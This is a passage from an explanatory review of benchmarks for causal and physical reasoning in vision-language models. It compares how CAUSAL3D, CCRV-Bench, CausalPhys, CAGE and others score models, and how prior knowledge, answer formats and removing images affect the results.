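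The water prompt also contains a labelling mistake. It correctly lists the water level's values as low, medium and high, but then defines "left" and "right" for water *level* as close to the glass and far from it, when those words apply to water *flow*. A model can probably work this out from the list of values, but the published scores don't show whether the mistake misled any model.

### Better results on the circuit

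When the robot arm moves, copying gets at most three of the four values right (75%), because every move between the listed positions switches at least one light on or off. Without examples, Qwen2.5-VL scored 93.5% on these questions, Gemini 91.1% and DeepSeek-VL2 27B 94.5%. These scores are well above 75%, so the models did predict how the move would affect the lights. The task is easier than predicting a shadow, since each light is only "on" or "off" and the rules state nearly all the information needed.

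Removing the rules had a clearer effect here than on target prediction. Accuracy fell in 29 of the 36 comparisons, rose in six and was unchanged in one. The largest drop was from 97.0% to 82.9%, for Gemini on the circuit without examples. One would expect this drop if Gemini had been using the rules, since the links from green and blue to red are invented. With eight examples in place of the rules, Gemini's accuracy recovered to 94.6%. Step-by-step reasoning changed scores by less than a point, if at all, for the two models tested.

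### Telling the failures apart

A model may answer a target prediction question wrongly because it missed a change or because it saw the change but didn't trace it to its source. We can partly separate these causes by calculating the expected score of a responder that sees every change but can't trace any of them, and so picks at random among the permitted variables that changed.

Half of the pendulum pairs involve a direct change to the shadow. In these, only one variable differs between the two pictures, so the responder is always right. In the other half, up to three variables differ, so it is right at least a third of the time. Its overall score is therefore at least 67%. The same calculation gives 83% for the water glass, where water flow is not a permitted answer, and at least 66% for the circuit.

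No model came near these figures on the pendulum or the water glass. The best published results, both from Gemini, are 49.5% and 55.7%. Poor tracing alone can't explain such low scores, so the models must often have missed the change or given an answer that didn't depend on the pictures.

The scores cannot separate those last two possibilities, except on the circuit, where Gemini's results without the rules show that it could see most of the changes. For the other scenes, the benchmark would also need to ask a simpler question, such as "Which variables differ between these two images?" A model that listed the differences correctly but still named the wrong target would have failed at tracing. The programs that generate the pairs already record every value before and after the intervention, so these records could supply the correct answers.

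## Familiar physics against invented rules

A model could name the pendulum's four causal arrows from remembered physics. To find out what the picture contributes, researchers have to make that knowledge useless, misleading or insufficient. Some invented causal rules that no textbook contains. Others hid the names of objects, added false claims to the question, swapped cause and effect in a description, or removed the picture.

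### Balls, blocks and cones

*CAUSAL3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of familiar and invented rules. It contains 19 sets of three-dimensional scenes, each with 10,000 samples and two to five causal variables. Eight sets follow real physics: a mirror, a spring, a seesaw, a convex lens, a magnet, a parabola, leaking water, and a pendulum with its shadow. The other 11, which the researchers call hypothetical, contain only simple solids such as a ball, a block and a cone, and the size of one solid depends on the sizes of others.

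A program picks random values for the variables that have no causes and calculates the rest. The 3D graphics software Blender then draws the scene. For the spring, the program picks the weight W of a block and the stiffness k of the spring, and calculates the stretch from Hooke's law, X = W/k. In one hypothetical set it picks the ball's volume A and the block's height B, and calculates the base area of the cone as

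C = 0.4A + 0.7B

Nobody could guess this rule from experience with balls and cones. The invented links from green and blue to red in Causal Circuit serve the same purpose, but here every causal link in the scene is invented.

Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a few images of a scene, listed its variables and asked for the whole causal graph as a matrix of ones and zeros. They tried four prompts: a plain description of the task, one that told the model it was an expert in causal discovery, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with three solved examples. They ran each setting ten times and averaged the F1 scores. The spring graph, for example, has one arrow from weight to stretch and another from stiffness to stretch. A model that finds both but adds a false arrow from weight to stiffness has a recall of 1, a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8.

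All three models scored clearly better on the physical scenes than on the hypothetical ones, where they did poorly. Their scores on the physical scenes fell as the number of variables grew. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on remembered physical laws and could not work out a hidden rule from a few pictures.

The first solved example in the fourth prompt is the spring scene itself, with the correct matrix, so a model could have copied its answer for that scene. This makes the physical scores slightly less reliable.

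### Rules that fit in both directions

Models may also score low on the hypothetical scenes because many of the pictures do not contain the answer. In the simplest set, the cube's volume is always 1.5 times the ball's. The pictures would look the same whether the ball's volume determined the cube's or the cube's determined the ball's, so a model cannot infer the causal direction from them.

A three-variable set has the same problem. Its rules are B = 4A and C = −10A + 10B, so C = 30A. Every picture shows a ball, a block and a cone in fixed proportion, and any of the three could cause the other two. Four of the 11 hypothetical sets have equations that reduce to fixed proportions in this way. More pictures would not help, because nobody intervenes to change one solid independently of the others.

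Six of the other sets contain a v-structure, such as the cone that depends on both the ball and the block, so enough pictures would reveal the direction of the arrows that meet there, though a few would rarely be enough.

The physical scenes are no more informative. In the mirror set, the angle of the outgoing light always equals the angle of the incoming light, and a still picture doesn't show which way the light travels. A model that gets the causal direction right has used physics or the words "incident" and "outgoing". The gap between the two kinds of scene is therefore good evidence that prior knowledge raises scores. It is much weaker evidence about whether the models could infer an invented rule from pictures that contained enough information to determine it, such as a full set of before-and-after pairs.

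Changing the camera angle or the background does not change the causal graph, so a model that used only the variable names would score the same each time. The scores changed, however, so the pictures had some influence on the answers. The front view, which a person would probably choose, was not always the best, and realistic backgrounds made the task harder than plain ones. Showing several views at once lowered scores for the spring but raised them for the parabola, which has four variables and a nonlinear rule. Much of the pictures' influence may have been distraction, since a cluttered background contains no information about how springs work.

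### Mirrors, lenses and magnets

Liu and colleagues also showed three models a few images of a physical scene and asked what would happen if one variable changed. The models chose from a list of answers. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Reflection | Convex lens | Magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 96.7 | 13.3 |

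They attribute this to the models answering mostly from prior knowledge and largely ignoring the pictures, which contained the correct answer. In one failure they show, the model overlooked a plainly visible cue.

The perfect scores fit this account. Someone who remembers that light leaves a mirror at the same angle it arrives can predict what happens when the incoming angle changes without seeing a picture. The magnet scene is different because the direction of a compass needle depends on the magnet's orientation and the needle's position relative to it. A viewer can tell from general knowledge that the needle will respond, but has to read its position from the image to predict which way it will point.

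However, the magnet question is also harder because its equation describes the field around a two-poled magnet, which curves from one pole to the other. A model could identify the needle correctly and still get the curve wrong. Gemini's score of 0% suggests a consistent mistake rather than guessing, but that mistake could come from an error about magnetic fields. A run without the images would help separate the two explanations, because unchanged answers would mean the models had not used the pictures. All three models date from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are much stronger.

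### Photographs with the names removed

CCRV-Bench, which Gao and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps ordinary physics and tries to block the shortcuts in the wording instead. It uses 100 everyday photographs in which human reviewers had confirmed a visible physical interaction, such as a man catching a frisbee. GPT-5.1 wrote two questions per photograph for each of four tasks, which makes 800 questions:

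- Discovery: which object acts on which, and how? ("What action is the man on the right performing that affects the frisbee?")
- Prediction: what will the action lead to next?
- Diagnosis: what explains the state that the photograph shows?
- Intervention outcome: what would happen if someone removed or released something, for instance if the man let go?

Each question also appears in four other versions, one for each constraint. The first replaces object names with labels such as "Node_C" and gives the pixel coordinates of each node. In the second, the model must give the coordinates of a point on the relevant object along with its explanation. The third adds a false claim, for example that the man is ignoring the frisbee, and tells the model to check it against the image. The fourth limits the answer to a few words without punctuation.

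The main score has three levels. L1 is 1 if the answer identifies the right objects and 0 otherwise, L2 does the same for the physical mechanism, and L3 for the outcome or conclusion. A level counts only if the answer also passes the levels below it:

score = (L1 + L1·L2 + L1·L2·L3) / 3

An answer that gives the right objects and outcome but the wrong mechanism scores one third, even though two of its three parts are correct. An answer that misidentifies the objects scores zero, even if its outcome is correct. A lucky guess about the outcome therefore earns no credit.

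Gao and colleagues tested 14 models. The table gives the scores of three of them in per cent, with the average of all 14.

| Version of the question | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 89.3 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 77.3 |
| Objects renamed | 77.0 | 75.5 | 48.6 | 54.4 |
| Coordinates required | 75.5 | 74.8 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| False claim to check | 97.7 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
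| A few words only | 65.7 | 63.3 | 58.8 | 54.4 |
| Average with a constraint | 79.0 | 77.2 | 60.1 | 60.2 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 score almost the same without the constraints, but adding them lowers Gemini's score by 29.7 points and GPT-5.5's by 10.4. Of the four tasks, predicting the outcome of an intervention had the largest average drop, at 22.3 points, compared with 12.7 for discovery. GPT-5.5's discovery score stayed at 82.3%, but its intervention score fell from 94.2% to 76.6%.

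All 14 models scored higher with the false claims than without them. A false claim is easy to reject when it comes with a warning, and rejecting it can reveal part of the answer. For example, if the man isn't ignoring the frisbee, he is probably doing something with it. Models also earn credit on these questions for rejecting the claim. When Gao and colleagues told four models to look for a possibly incorrect premise without supplying one, the average score did not improve. The high scores therefore don't show that models would notice a false premise without a warning.

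### Is a missing coordinate a causal failure?

A model might correctly infer that the man's hand stops the frisbee but fail to identify a pixel on the man. That would be an error in locating him rather than in causal reasoning, though it would still matter for a robot.

Gao and colleagues partly allow for this. A program checks the coordinates separately, and the causal score in the table depends on the written explanation. They also publish a combined score that gives zero to any answer that breaks its constraint, and it can be much lower than the causal score. MiniMax-M3 has a causal score of 74.0% under constraints, but it followed them in only 38.2% of its answers, so its combined score is 34.2%.

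The explanations themselves still got worse when the model had to give coordinates, falling from an average of 77.3% to 41.9%. A further control suggests that the cause was usually the answer format or the scoring, and seldom a failure of causal reasoning. Gao and colleagues gave five models the image, the question, and the correct causal answer with its rationale. The models still scored only 58.0% on the coordinate questions, up from 47.0%. InternVL3-38B rose by less than two points, to 33.8%.

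Human graders also found that the coordinate constraint lowered scores less. Three people marked a sample of 280 answers, 56 for each version of the question. They scored answers to the coordinate questions at 76.2%, against 90.5% for questions without a constraint. Of the three harmful constraints, coordinates lowered scores the least in this sample but the most in the full results, which GPT-5.1 marked. The samples are small and do not match question for question, but they are a reason not to treat the 41.9% as a measure of causal understanding.

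The same doubt applies to the gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. About 87% of the difference in their losses comes from two constraints, coordinates and renamed objects. The renamed objects also depend on coordinates, because the model uses the pixel numbers to identify which object is "Node_C". A related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the renamed questions without the photograph (58.2%) than with it (48.3%). It may have matched the pixel numbers to the wrong objects, a mistake it couldn't make without an image. If so, much of what looks like fragile causal reasoning in Gemini is difficulty identifying objects by their pixel coordinates.

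### Cause and effect swapped

Two benchmarks from 2025, VQA-Causal and VCR-Causal, pair each photograph with two sentences, one of which swaps the cause and effect given in the other. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each pair from a "why" question about the photograph and its answer. For example, one sentence might attribute the water on the ground to rain, while the other attributes the rain to the water on the ground. Both mention the same objects and events, so recognising what is in the picture doesn't help a model choose between them. The sentences use 12 causal expressions, such as "is due to", "because" and "leads to".

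On VQA-Causal, guessing scores 50% and people score about 99%. Nine models that rate how well a caption fits an image all scored between 48.5% and 51.6%. The same nine scored between 72% and 96% on a companion test in which the wrong caption mentioned a different object or activity. Among models that generate text, LLaVA 1.6 scored 58.1% on VQA-Causal and Qwen3-VL scored 42.0%.

A model can average near 50% and still strongly prefer one order of cause and effect. In a true sentence, the effect comes first with expressions such as "is due to", and the cause comes first with expressions such as "leads to". NegCLIP, one of the caption-rating models, averaged about 65% on the seven expressions of the first kind and 31% on the five of the second. It preferred the sentence with the effect first about two thirds of the time, whatever the expression meant. FLAVA preferred the sentence with the cause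 first.

This failure differs from the one in the hypothetical scenes because prior knowledge would be enough here. Everyone knows that puddles do not cause rain, but the models either lacked that knowledge in a usable form or could not connect it to the wording. The designers suspect the training data, because only roughly 0.08% of about 5.2 million captions they sampled from a common training set contained a causal expression. When they trained NegCLIP further on pairs of correct and reversed captions, its score rose from 50.9% to 61.5% on VQA-Causal and from 51.3% to 57.4% on VCR-Causal, whose images were not used in that training.

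The two benchmarks are weak tests of how models use visual evidence, because models hardly need the pictures to answer the questions. Vicuna 1.5, a language model with no vision encoder, scored 56.0% on VCR-Causal, higher than LLaVA 1.5, which is built on Vicuna and can process the images.

### Taking the picture away

The simplest control is to ask the same questions without the image. The difference between the two scores is what the image added:

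visual gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

If a model scores 90% either way, the benchmark has not tested its use of pictures, however difficult the questions look.

Images can add surprisingly little to a model's benchmark score. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks of general and medical image understanding. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, and often described the missing images in detail as if they were there. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. By learning patterns in how people write such questions, it outscored every leading model and beat the radiologists by more than ten points.

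GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without comment. A researcher who runs only the test that asks the model to guess may therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark it can answer from text.

Several studies tested models on causal or physical questions with the images or video removed, and some of these question sets were much harder to answer that way. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) tests physical cause and effect in action planning. Without video, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models averaged 22–26% on its four-choice tasks, close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers visual intuition more broadly. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on its 522 tasks with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. In three attempts without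 them, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time, which is consistent with lucky guessing.

In CCRV-Bench, removing the photographs lowered the average score of five models from 81.6% to 22.7%. The three-level scoring exaggerates the drop. When the final outcome is scored separately, it was correct in 84.1% of answers with the photograph and 56.1% without it. Without the photographs, the models could often use language and common sense to predict what would happen, but not to identify which objects were involved and how.

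The results were quite different on the renamed version of the questions, where the five models averaged 58.5% with the photograph and 54.8% without it. The renaming is meant to stop models from guessing from object names, so the photograph should matter more. It probably adds little because the labels in the question already identify which two nodes to mention, so a model can pass the first level without seeing the photograph.

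*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the control with matched pairs of videos. In one video of each pair, someone pours a liquid into a differently shaped glass, spreads out a row of coins or squashes a piece of playdough without changing the amount. The other video has an identical setting, but the amount changes. The model receives a few frames and classifies the amount as the same, greater or smaller.

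When blank white images replaced the frames, 62 models answered "the same" in more than 70% of cases, regardless of their answers with the real frames. That answer is correct for only half of the test, much as always answering No is correct for most pairs of variables in CausalVLBench. With the real frames, models were right in only about 60% of the cases where the amount was unchanged, so the frames seem to have made them less likely to default to "the same" without giving them a better way to answer.

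Scoring the two videos in each pair together removes the benefit of such a habit. Of 112 models, 82 got both right in fewer than 10% of pairs, while random guessing among three answers would do so in about 11%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded 33%. Six people who took a sample of the test answered 98% of the questions correctly.

No one appears to have published a text-only run on the pendulum, the water glass, the coloured lights or Liu and colleagues' 19 sets by December 2026, though it would take little effort. The perfect single-image scores on the pendulum would probably stay the same without the image, since one picture cannot identify the graph anyway. The coloured lights would be more interesting, because Komanduri and colleagues found a few correct arrows there that the prompt does not reveal.

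### When the picture and the textbook disagree

Zečević and colleagues accept that using remembered physics is not a flaw in itself. A high score without the image shows that the questions don't require the image, and it shouldn't count against the model.

This defence holds as long as the knowledge applies to the case at hand. It fails when the image shows something that the knowledge rules out or makes unlikely. Probability theory expresses this as a rule for combining the two:

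odds after looking = odds before looking × (how likely the image is if the new rule holds ÷ how likely it is if the familiar rule holds)

Suppose a viewer gives odds of 99 to 1 that gravity in a simulated video points downwards. Then a resting ball accelerates towards the ceiling, which is, say, 10,000 times as likely if gravity points upwards. The odds are now about 100 to 1 in favour of upward gravity. If a picture fits both rules equally well, as a single pendulum picture does, the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 10,000, and the viewer should rely on prior knowledge. Giving the familiar answer is an error when the ratio strongly favours the unfamiliar rule.

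In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) simulated 3,382 videos, some with normal physics and others with altered gravity, friction, bounce or air resistance, or with a force that pushes moving objects sideways. In one task, models chose from four options which physical factor, if any, differed from normal. The researchers asked the models the same questions with and without the video frames, and counted how often a model answered "normal" about an altered scene.

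The table gives percentages for this task. The last column follows from the published totals and is approximate.

| Model | Altered scenes called normal, text only | Altered scenes called normal, with frames | Altered scenes correct, with frames | Normal scenes correct, with frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95 | 64 | 21 | 91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 | 35 | 31 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 10 | 59 | 37 |
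| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 | 5 | 53 | 14 |

Qwen3.8-27B does very well on normal scenes, but it also labels most of the altered ones normal. Its answers follow ordinary physics even when the objects shown violate it. A test with only normal scenes could not have distinguished this bias from accurate observation.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better, identifying the altered factor in 59% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. Across all five tasks in the benchmark, the frames raised its score from 36.7% to 55.9%. Putting the same frames in random order lowered its score by 12 points, so it must have used the order of events. But Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna make a different mistake. They often report an alteration where there is none, perhaps because the question suggests one. None of the four models reliably gets both altered and unaltered scenes right, as following the evidence would require.

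Other studies also found that models favour familiar physics. In *QuantiPhy* (2025), models estimated physical quantities from a video and one given value, such as a size or a speed. The researchers multiplied the given value by factors from 0.001 to 700. Correct answers would have scaled in proportion, but the models' answers stayed close to real-world magnitudes, and even the best model's score fell by 70%. A person might also distrust a value 700 times too large, so the conflict with familiar physics is less clear here than with upward gravity. In *Principia* (2026), four models had to spot violations of physics in videos, including a long pendulum swinging faster than a short one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

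However, models sometimes answer from the image rather than from memory. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduces a set of images that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) describes a model that called a rainbow-coloured bearskin hat "rainbow" instead of "black". The paper traces that answer to the oddly coloured part of the image.

The wording of a question can determine whether a model answers from the image or from prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines cases in which a model, looking at the same blue strawberry, answers "blue" when the question is about the picture and "red" when it is about strawberries in general. The question "Does light position directly cause shadow length to change?" does not mention the picture, so a model could reasonably read it as a question about lamps in general and answer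 from memory.

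## Grading the causal graph a model states

A Yes/No question like those in CausalVLBench names both variables, so the model only has to accept or reject the proposed link. In another kind of test, the model writes an explanation or a chain of arrows, and researchers score the links in it. This requires the model to choose the variables as well as the links. A model can't score by denying every link, because an answer without links contains no correct ones. But the score also depends on how complete the answer is, since the model may leave out links it could identify if asked.

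### Entities named and relations stated

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced CausalPhys, a set of 3,062 multiple-choice questions about photographs, image sequences and short video clips. The questions cover what is in a scene (951 questions), what will happen next (900), what would happen after a change (573) and which action would achieve a goal (638). For example, one question is which tool would take apart a toy vehicle, and another is whether two identical vases would fit inside each other.

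Ten graduate students in science and engineering wrote the questions and drew a causal graph for each one. The nodes are objects, attributes (such as the shape of a vase) and events. The model under test writes a short explanation and picks an answer. Another model, GPT-4o, then reads the explanation without the image and decides which nodes and arrows of the expert graph it contains. This gives two scores:

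- entity faithfulness = nodes mentioned ÷ nodes in the graph
- relation awareness = arrows stated ÷ arrows in the graph

Suppose a model explains a picture of the leaking glass like this: "The ball is large and the water level is high. The jet reaches far because of where the hole is." The explanation mentions all four variables, so its entity faithfulness is 100%. It states only one of the three true arrows, from hole position to water flow, so its relation awareness is 33%.

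If the explanation also claimed that the jet changes the size of the ball, neither score would fall. Relation awareness is a form of recall, and CausalPhys has no matching measure of precision, so false links don't lower a model's score. Even the direction of an arrow may not matter much, because the judge is asked only whether the explanation states a direct causal relation "between" the two nodes.

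Tang and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives average percentages for seven of them, including the best and the worst on relations.

| Model | Correct answers | Entities named | Relations stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 78B | 59.2 | 69.7 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 68.0 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3 | 66.0 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 27.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal 5.6B | 52.0 | 62.3 | 21.7 |
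| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 46.1 | 62.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 35.1 | 48.6 | 17.3 |

All 11 models named about 50% to 70% of the entities but stated only 17% to 31% of the relations. Tang and colleagues conclude that models recognise the objects in a scene but fail to combine them into a causal structure.

### Links that a model leaves unsaid

A model can identify a causal link without mentioning it, and the CausalPhys prompt does little to encourage mentioning links. It calls for a concise explanation, which one line sets at one sentence and another at up to eight, and it never mentions causal links. The judge is instructed to mark a link False if the explanation doesn't clearly state it. An explanation that a toy needs a Phillips screwdriver because it has cross-shaped screws would be a good answer, but it might state only one or two links of a larger graph.

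The graphs also include arrows that connect an object with an attribute describing it, such as a vase and its shape, and a normal explanation is unlikely to state these as causal links. The sentence "The vase has a narrow opening" mentions both nodes but lacks the causal wording that the judge requires. Descriptions like this raise entity faithfulness but not relation awareness, so part of the difference between the two scores comes from how they are defined, and the size of that part depends on how many such arrows the graphs contain.

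Models that state more relations don't reliably answer more accurately either. Mistral Small stated more relations than Phi-4-Multimodal, but its accuracy was about six points lower.

The judge itself seems to be a smaller problem. On 320 test cases, GPT-5.4 and a trained human annotator agreed on relations with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is reassuring, although the published scores come from GPT-4o. It also shows only that the two read the explanations the same way, and neither could detect relations that a model had inferred but left out.

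After the explanation, the model could be asked yes/no questions about each link it omitted, along with some false links. If it accepts the true links and rejects the false ones, it had probably inferred the omitted links without stating them.

### Arrow chains for photographs

CAGE, the benchmark in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, avoids some of this uncertainty by asking models to state the causal links. It has 49,500 questions about 5,500 everyday photographs, with three questions per photograph at each of Pearl's three levels. For a photograph of a beach, the model has to predict what would happen to the umbrellas if a strong wind began to blow from the mountains.

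The models answered each question in two conditions. In one they wrote only prose. In the other, for questions about interventions and counterfactuals, they first wrote a causal chain such as

strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple

and then explained it in prose. The chain needs at least one arrow for an intervention and two for a counterfactual. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the prose and the chains from 0 to 10.

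The Abstraction Gap compares the prose score from the first condition with the chain score from the second:

Abstraction Gap = (prose score − chain score) / prose score

On counterfactual questions, CogVLM2 scored 8.11 for prose and 1.37 for chains, a gap of (8.11 − 1.37) / 8.11 = 0.83. LLaVA-NeXT scored 7.94 and 7.61, so its gap was only 0.04.

The next table shows the results for eight open models on 500 photographs. The scores are averages over the intervention and counterfactual questions.

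| Model | Prose | Chains | Abstraction Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat 7B | 8.1 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| InternVL2 76B | 7.3 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-CoT 11B | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| CogVLM2 19B | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 8B | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

The paper's main claim is that seven of the eight models score 6 to 8 on prose but below 2.5 on chains. Its detailed scores fit this description for only four of the seven: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-RLHF, CogVLM2 and mPLUG-Owl2. Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2 score above the stated range on chains, and LLaVA-CoT scores below it on prose. All seven still have a gap of at least 0.5 between prose and chains, while LLaVA-NeXT has almost none.

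Of two newer models, Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31 between its prose and chain scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had practically none, with 8.6 for prose and 8.5 for chains. The gap is therefore not a fixed limit of VLMs. It also doesn't simply shrink with size, since InternVL2 is by far the largest of the eight.

### Missing arrows or missing knowledge

*The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* interprets a large gap between a model's prose and chain scores as a sign that fluent prose hides a lack of structural understanding. One of its examples suggests that the gap can instead come from the format of the answer. The models were shown a photograph of a skateboarder and asked how nightfall would affect his actions and safety. MiniGPT-4 explained in prose that darkness would make obstacles harder to see and increase the risk of accidents. GPT-4o gave the prose 8 points but gave the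 chain 0 because the answer had no arrows. LLaVA-NeXT made nearly the same causal claims but wrote them as "Night → Reduced Visibility → Increased Risk of Accidents", and got 9 for its chain.

Omitted chains were very common in some models, as a count of their outputs shows (in per cent).

| Model | Prose without a chain | Blank | Other | Followed the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2 | 81.3 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
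| MiniGPT-4 | 61.1 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 11.4 | 76.4 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1.1 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 89.0 |

LLaVA-RLHF's prose score also fell, from 6.8 to 1.6, when the model had to write a chain first. Blank outputs count as zero, and only 23.6% of its outputs weren't blank. Those averaged 1.6 / 0.236, or about 6.8 again, so the request for a chain lowered the score mainly by stopping the model from answering.

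The paper argues that a fault in the test software can't explain the blanks, since other models produced none under the same conditions. That seems right, but the same pattern would appear if some models were worse than others at following unfamiliar instructions.

The researchers replaced the arrows with commas to test the effect of the format. MiniGPT-4's gap widened from 0.70 to 0.99, which they take as evidence that arrows were not the obstacle. However, a comma-separated list is also a strict format, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish weak causal reasoning from trouble with this kind of output.

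Changing the order helped the models more. When they wrote the prose before the chain, the gap shrank in all four models tested, and Qwen-VL-Chat's fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Evidently, it could turn most of its explanations into chains once it had written them. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 still had gaps of 0.54 and 0.74, so the order accounted for only part of their gaps.

Much of the measured loss probably comes from the required answer format, as with the coordinate questions in CCRV-Bench. CAGE is good evidence that some models cannot reliably put a causal explanation into a requested structure, which matters if a program has to read the result. It is weaker evidence that they don't understand the causal relations they describe.

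High chain scores also call for caution, because the judges see the photograph, its captions and the question but no reference chain, so they grade each chain on plausibility. Most people could predict what a strong wind does to beach umbrellas without seeing this beach. LLaVA-NeXT's score of 7.7 therefore shows that it can write common knowledge as a causal chain, which is useful but doesn't require much visual evidence.

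### Graphs without equations

The true causal graph for the pendulum comes from the program that renders the pendulum images. Ordinary photographs have no such program, so people drew the graphs for CausalPhys, and GPT-4o wrote the reference chains for CAGE.

It is hard to say which links are direct when the variables aren't specified. The prompt in CausalVLBench lists four variables, but a photograph of a beach has no such list. "Strong wind → umbrellas topple" is a correct graph over two variables, and adding the force on the umbrellas gives a correct graph over three. Yet CAGE's marking instructions treat "Midnight → Stars" as only partly correct because it leaves out the dark sky. A model can therefore lose marks merely for describing a process in coarser steps than the person or model that wrote the answer key.

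One remedy is to give annotators an explicit rule. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CauSight*, had 50 trained annotators label causal links between objects in 32,256 photographs, a collection they call VCG-32K. One object is a cause of another's state if three conditions hold:

- The two objects touch.
- The presence of the cause keeps the other object in its current state.
- Removing the cause would end that state.

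For example, if a laptop supports a stack of books with a glass on top, removing the laptop would bring down the books and the glass. The last condition describes an intervention, do(laptop = absent), which the annotators only imagine. The annotators had to reach 95% accuracy on practice images before they started, and ten senior annotators checked their work.

The rule is clear, but it covers only part of what "cause" usually means. A lamp does not touch the shadow it casts, so under this rule the pendulum scene would lose its two arrows from light position. In Causal Circuit, the green and blue lights would no longer count as causes of the red one.

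Human labels also limit what a test can reveal about a model's use of prior knowledge. The annotators judge a photograph by ordinary physics, and so can the model. If the glass were secretly glued to the wall, both would give the same wrong answer, and the error would go unnoticed because nobody removed the laptop. With a simulated scene, a researcher can check the answer key by changing one variable and running the program again. With a photograph, the researcher can only ask another annotator about a disputed arrow, and agreement shows only that people share a belief about the scene.

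Photographs, however, vary far more than three simulated scenes. VCG-32K has 2,287 kinds of object and about 5.75 causal links per image. A model can't memorise one graph and repeat it for a thousand pictures, as it could with the pendulum.

### Training on answers or on graphs

Expert graphs can be used to train models as well as to grade them. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 2,765 of their questions and tested it on the other 297. They compared three kinds of training data: answers alone, answers with free-form explanations, and answers with explanations based on the graphs. GPT-4o wrote the graph-based explanations by turning each expert graph into a paragraph that led to the correct answer.

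| Training | Accuracy | Entity faithfulness | Relation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.598 | 0.213 |
| Answers only | 0.676 | 0.325 | 0.091 |
| Free-form explanations | 0.657 | 0.428 | 0.208 |
| Graph-based explanations | 0.707 | 0.597 | 0.255 |

Training on answers alone raised the model's accuracy by 14 points but cut its relation awareness by more than half. Tang and colleagues say this training turned the model into a "guesser". But the share of entities the model mentioned fell almost as steeply, and it is unlikely to have stopped recognising the objects in a scene while answering more questions about that scene correctly. More likely, it wrote less because it had been trained on single-letter answers. This result is the best reason not to treat relation awareness as a measure of causal knowledge.

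Graph-based training gave the highest accuracy, but its lead over answer-only training was nine questions out of 297 (210 correct against 201). With so few questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points. The difference in relation awareness is larger, but the graph-trained model was trained on paragraphs written from the same kind of graph that the test uses for scoring. Even so, it omitted three quarters of the relations.

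A test on different questions is more convincing. On PhysBench, a separate benchmark of physical understanding, graph-based training raised the model's accuracy from 58.3% to 62.3% without further tuning. Accuracy rose most on questions about relationships between objects, from 73.0% to 81.1%. PhysBench does not score explanations, so learning to write in the rewarded style would not raise the model's accuracy.

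The comparison includes only the untrained model and the graph-trained one, so training on the answers alone might have helped just as much. The sample may also have been small. The scores of 73.0% and 81.1% match 27 and 30 correct answers out of 37, and if that was the sample size, the gain on relationships was three questions.

CAGE ran a larger, less successful training experiment. It trained five models on 45,000 questions about 5,000 photographs, and two thirds of these examples included a causal chain. The models' chain scores on counterfactual questions changed as follows.

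| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.61 | 7.28 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 4.28 | 6.47 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.05 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 1.60 | 3.70 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

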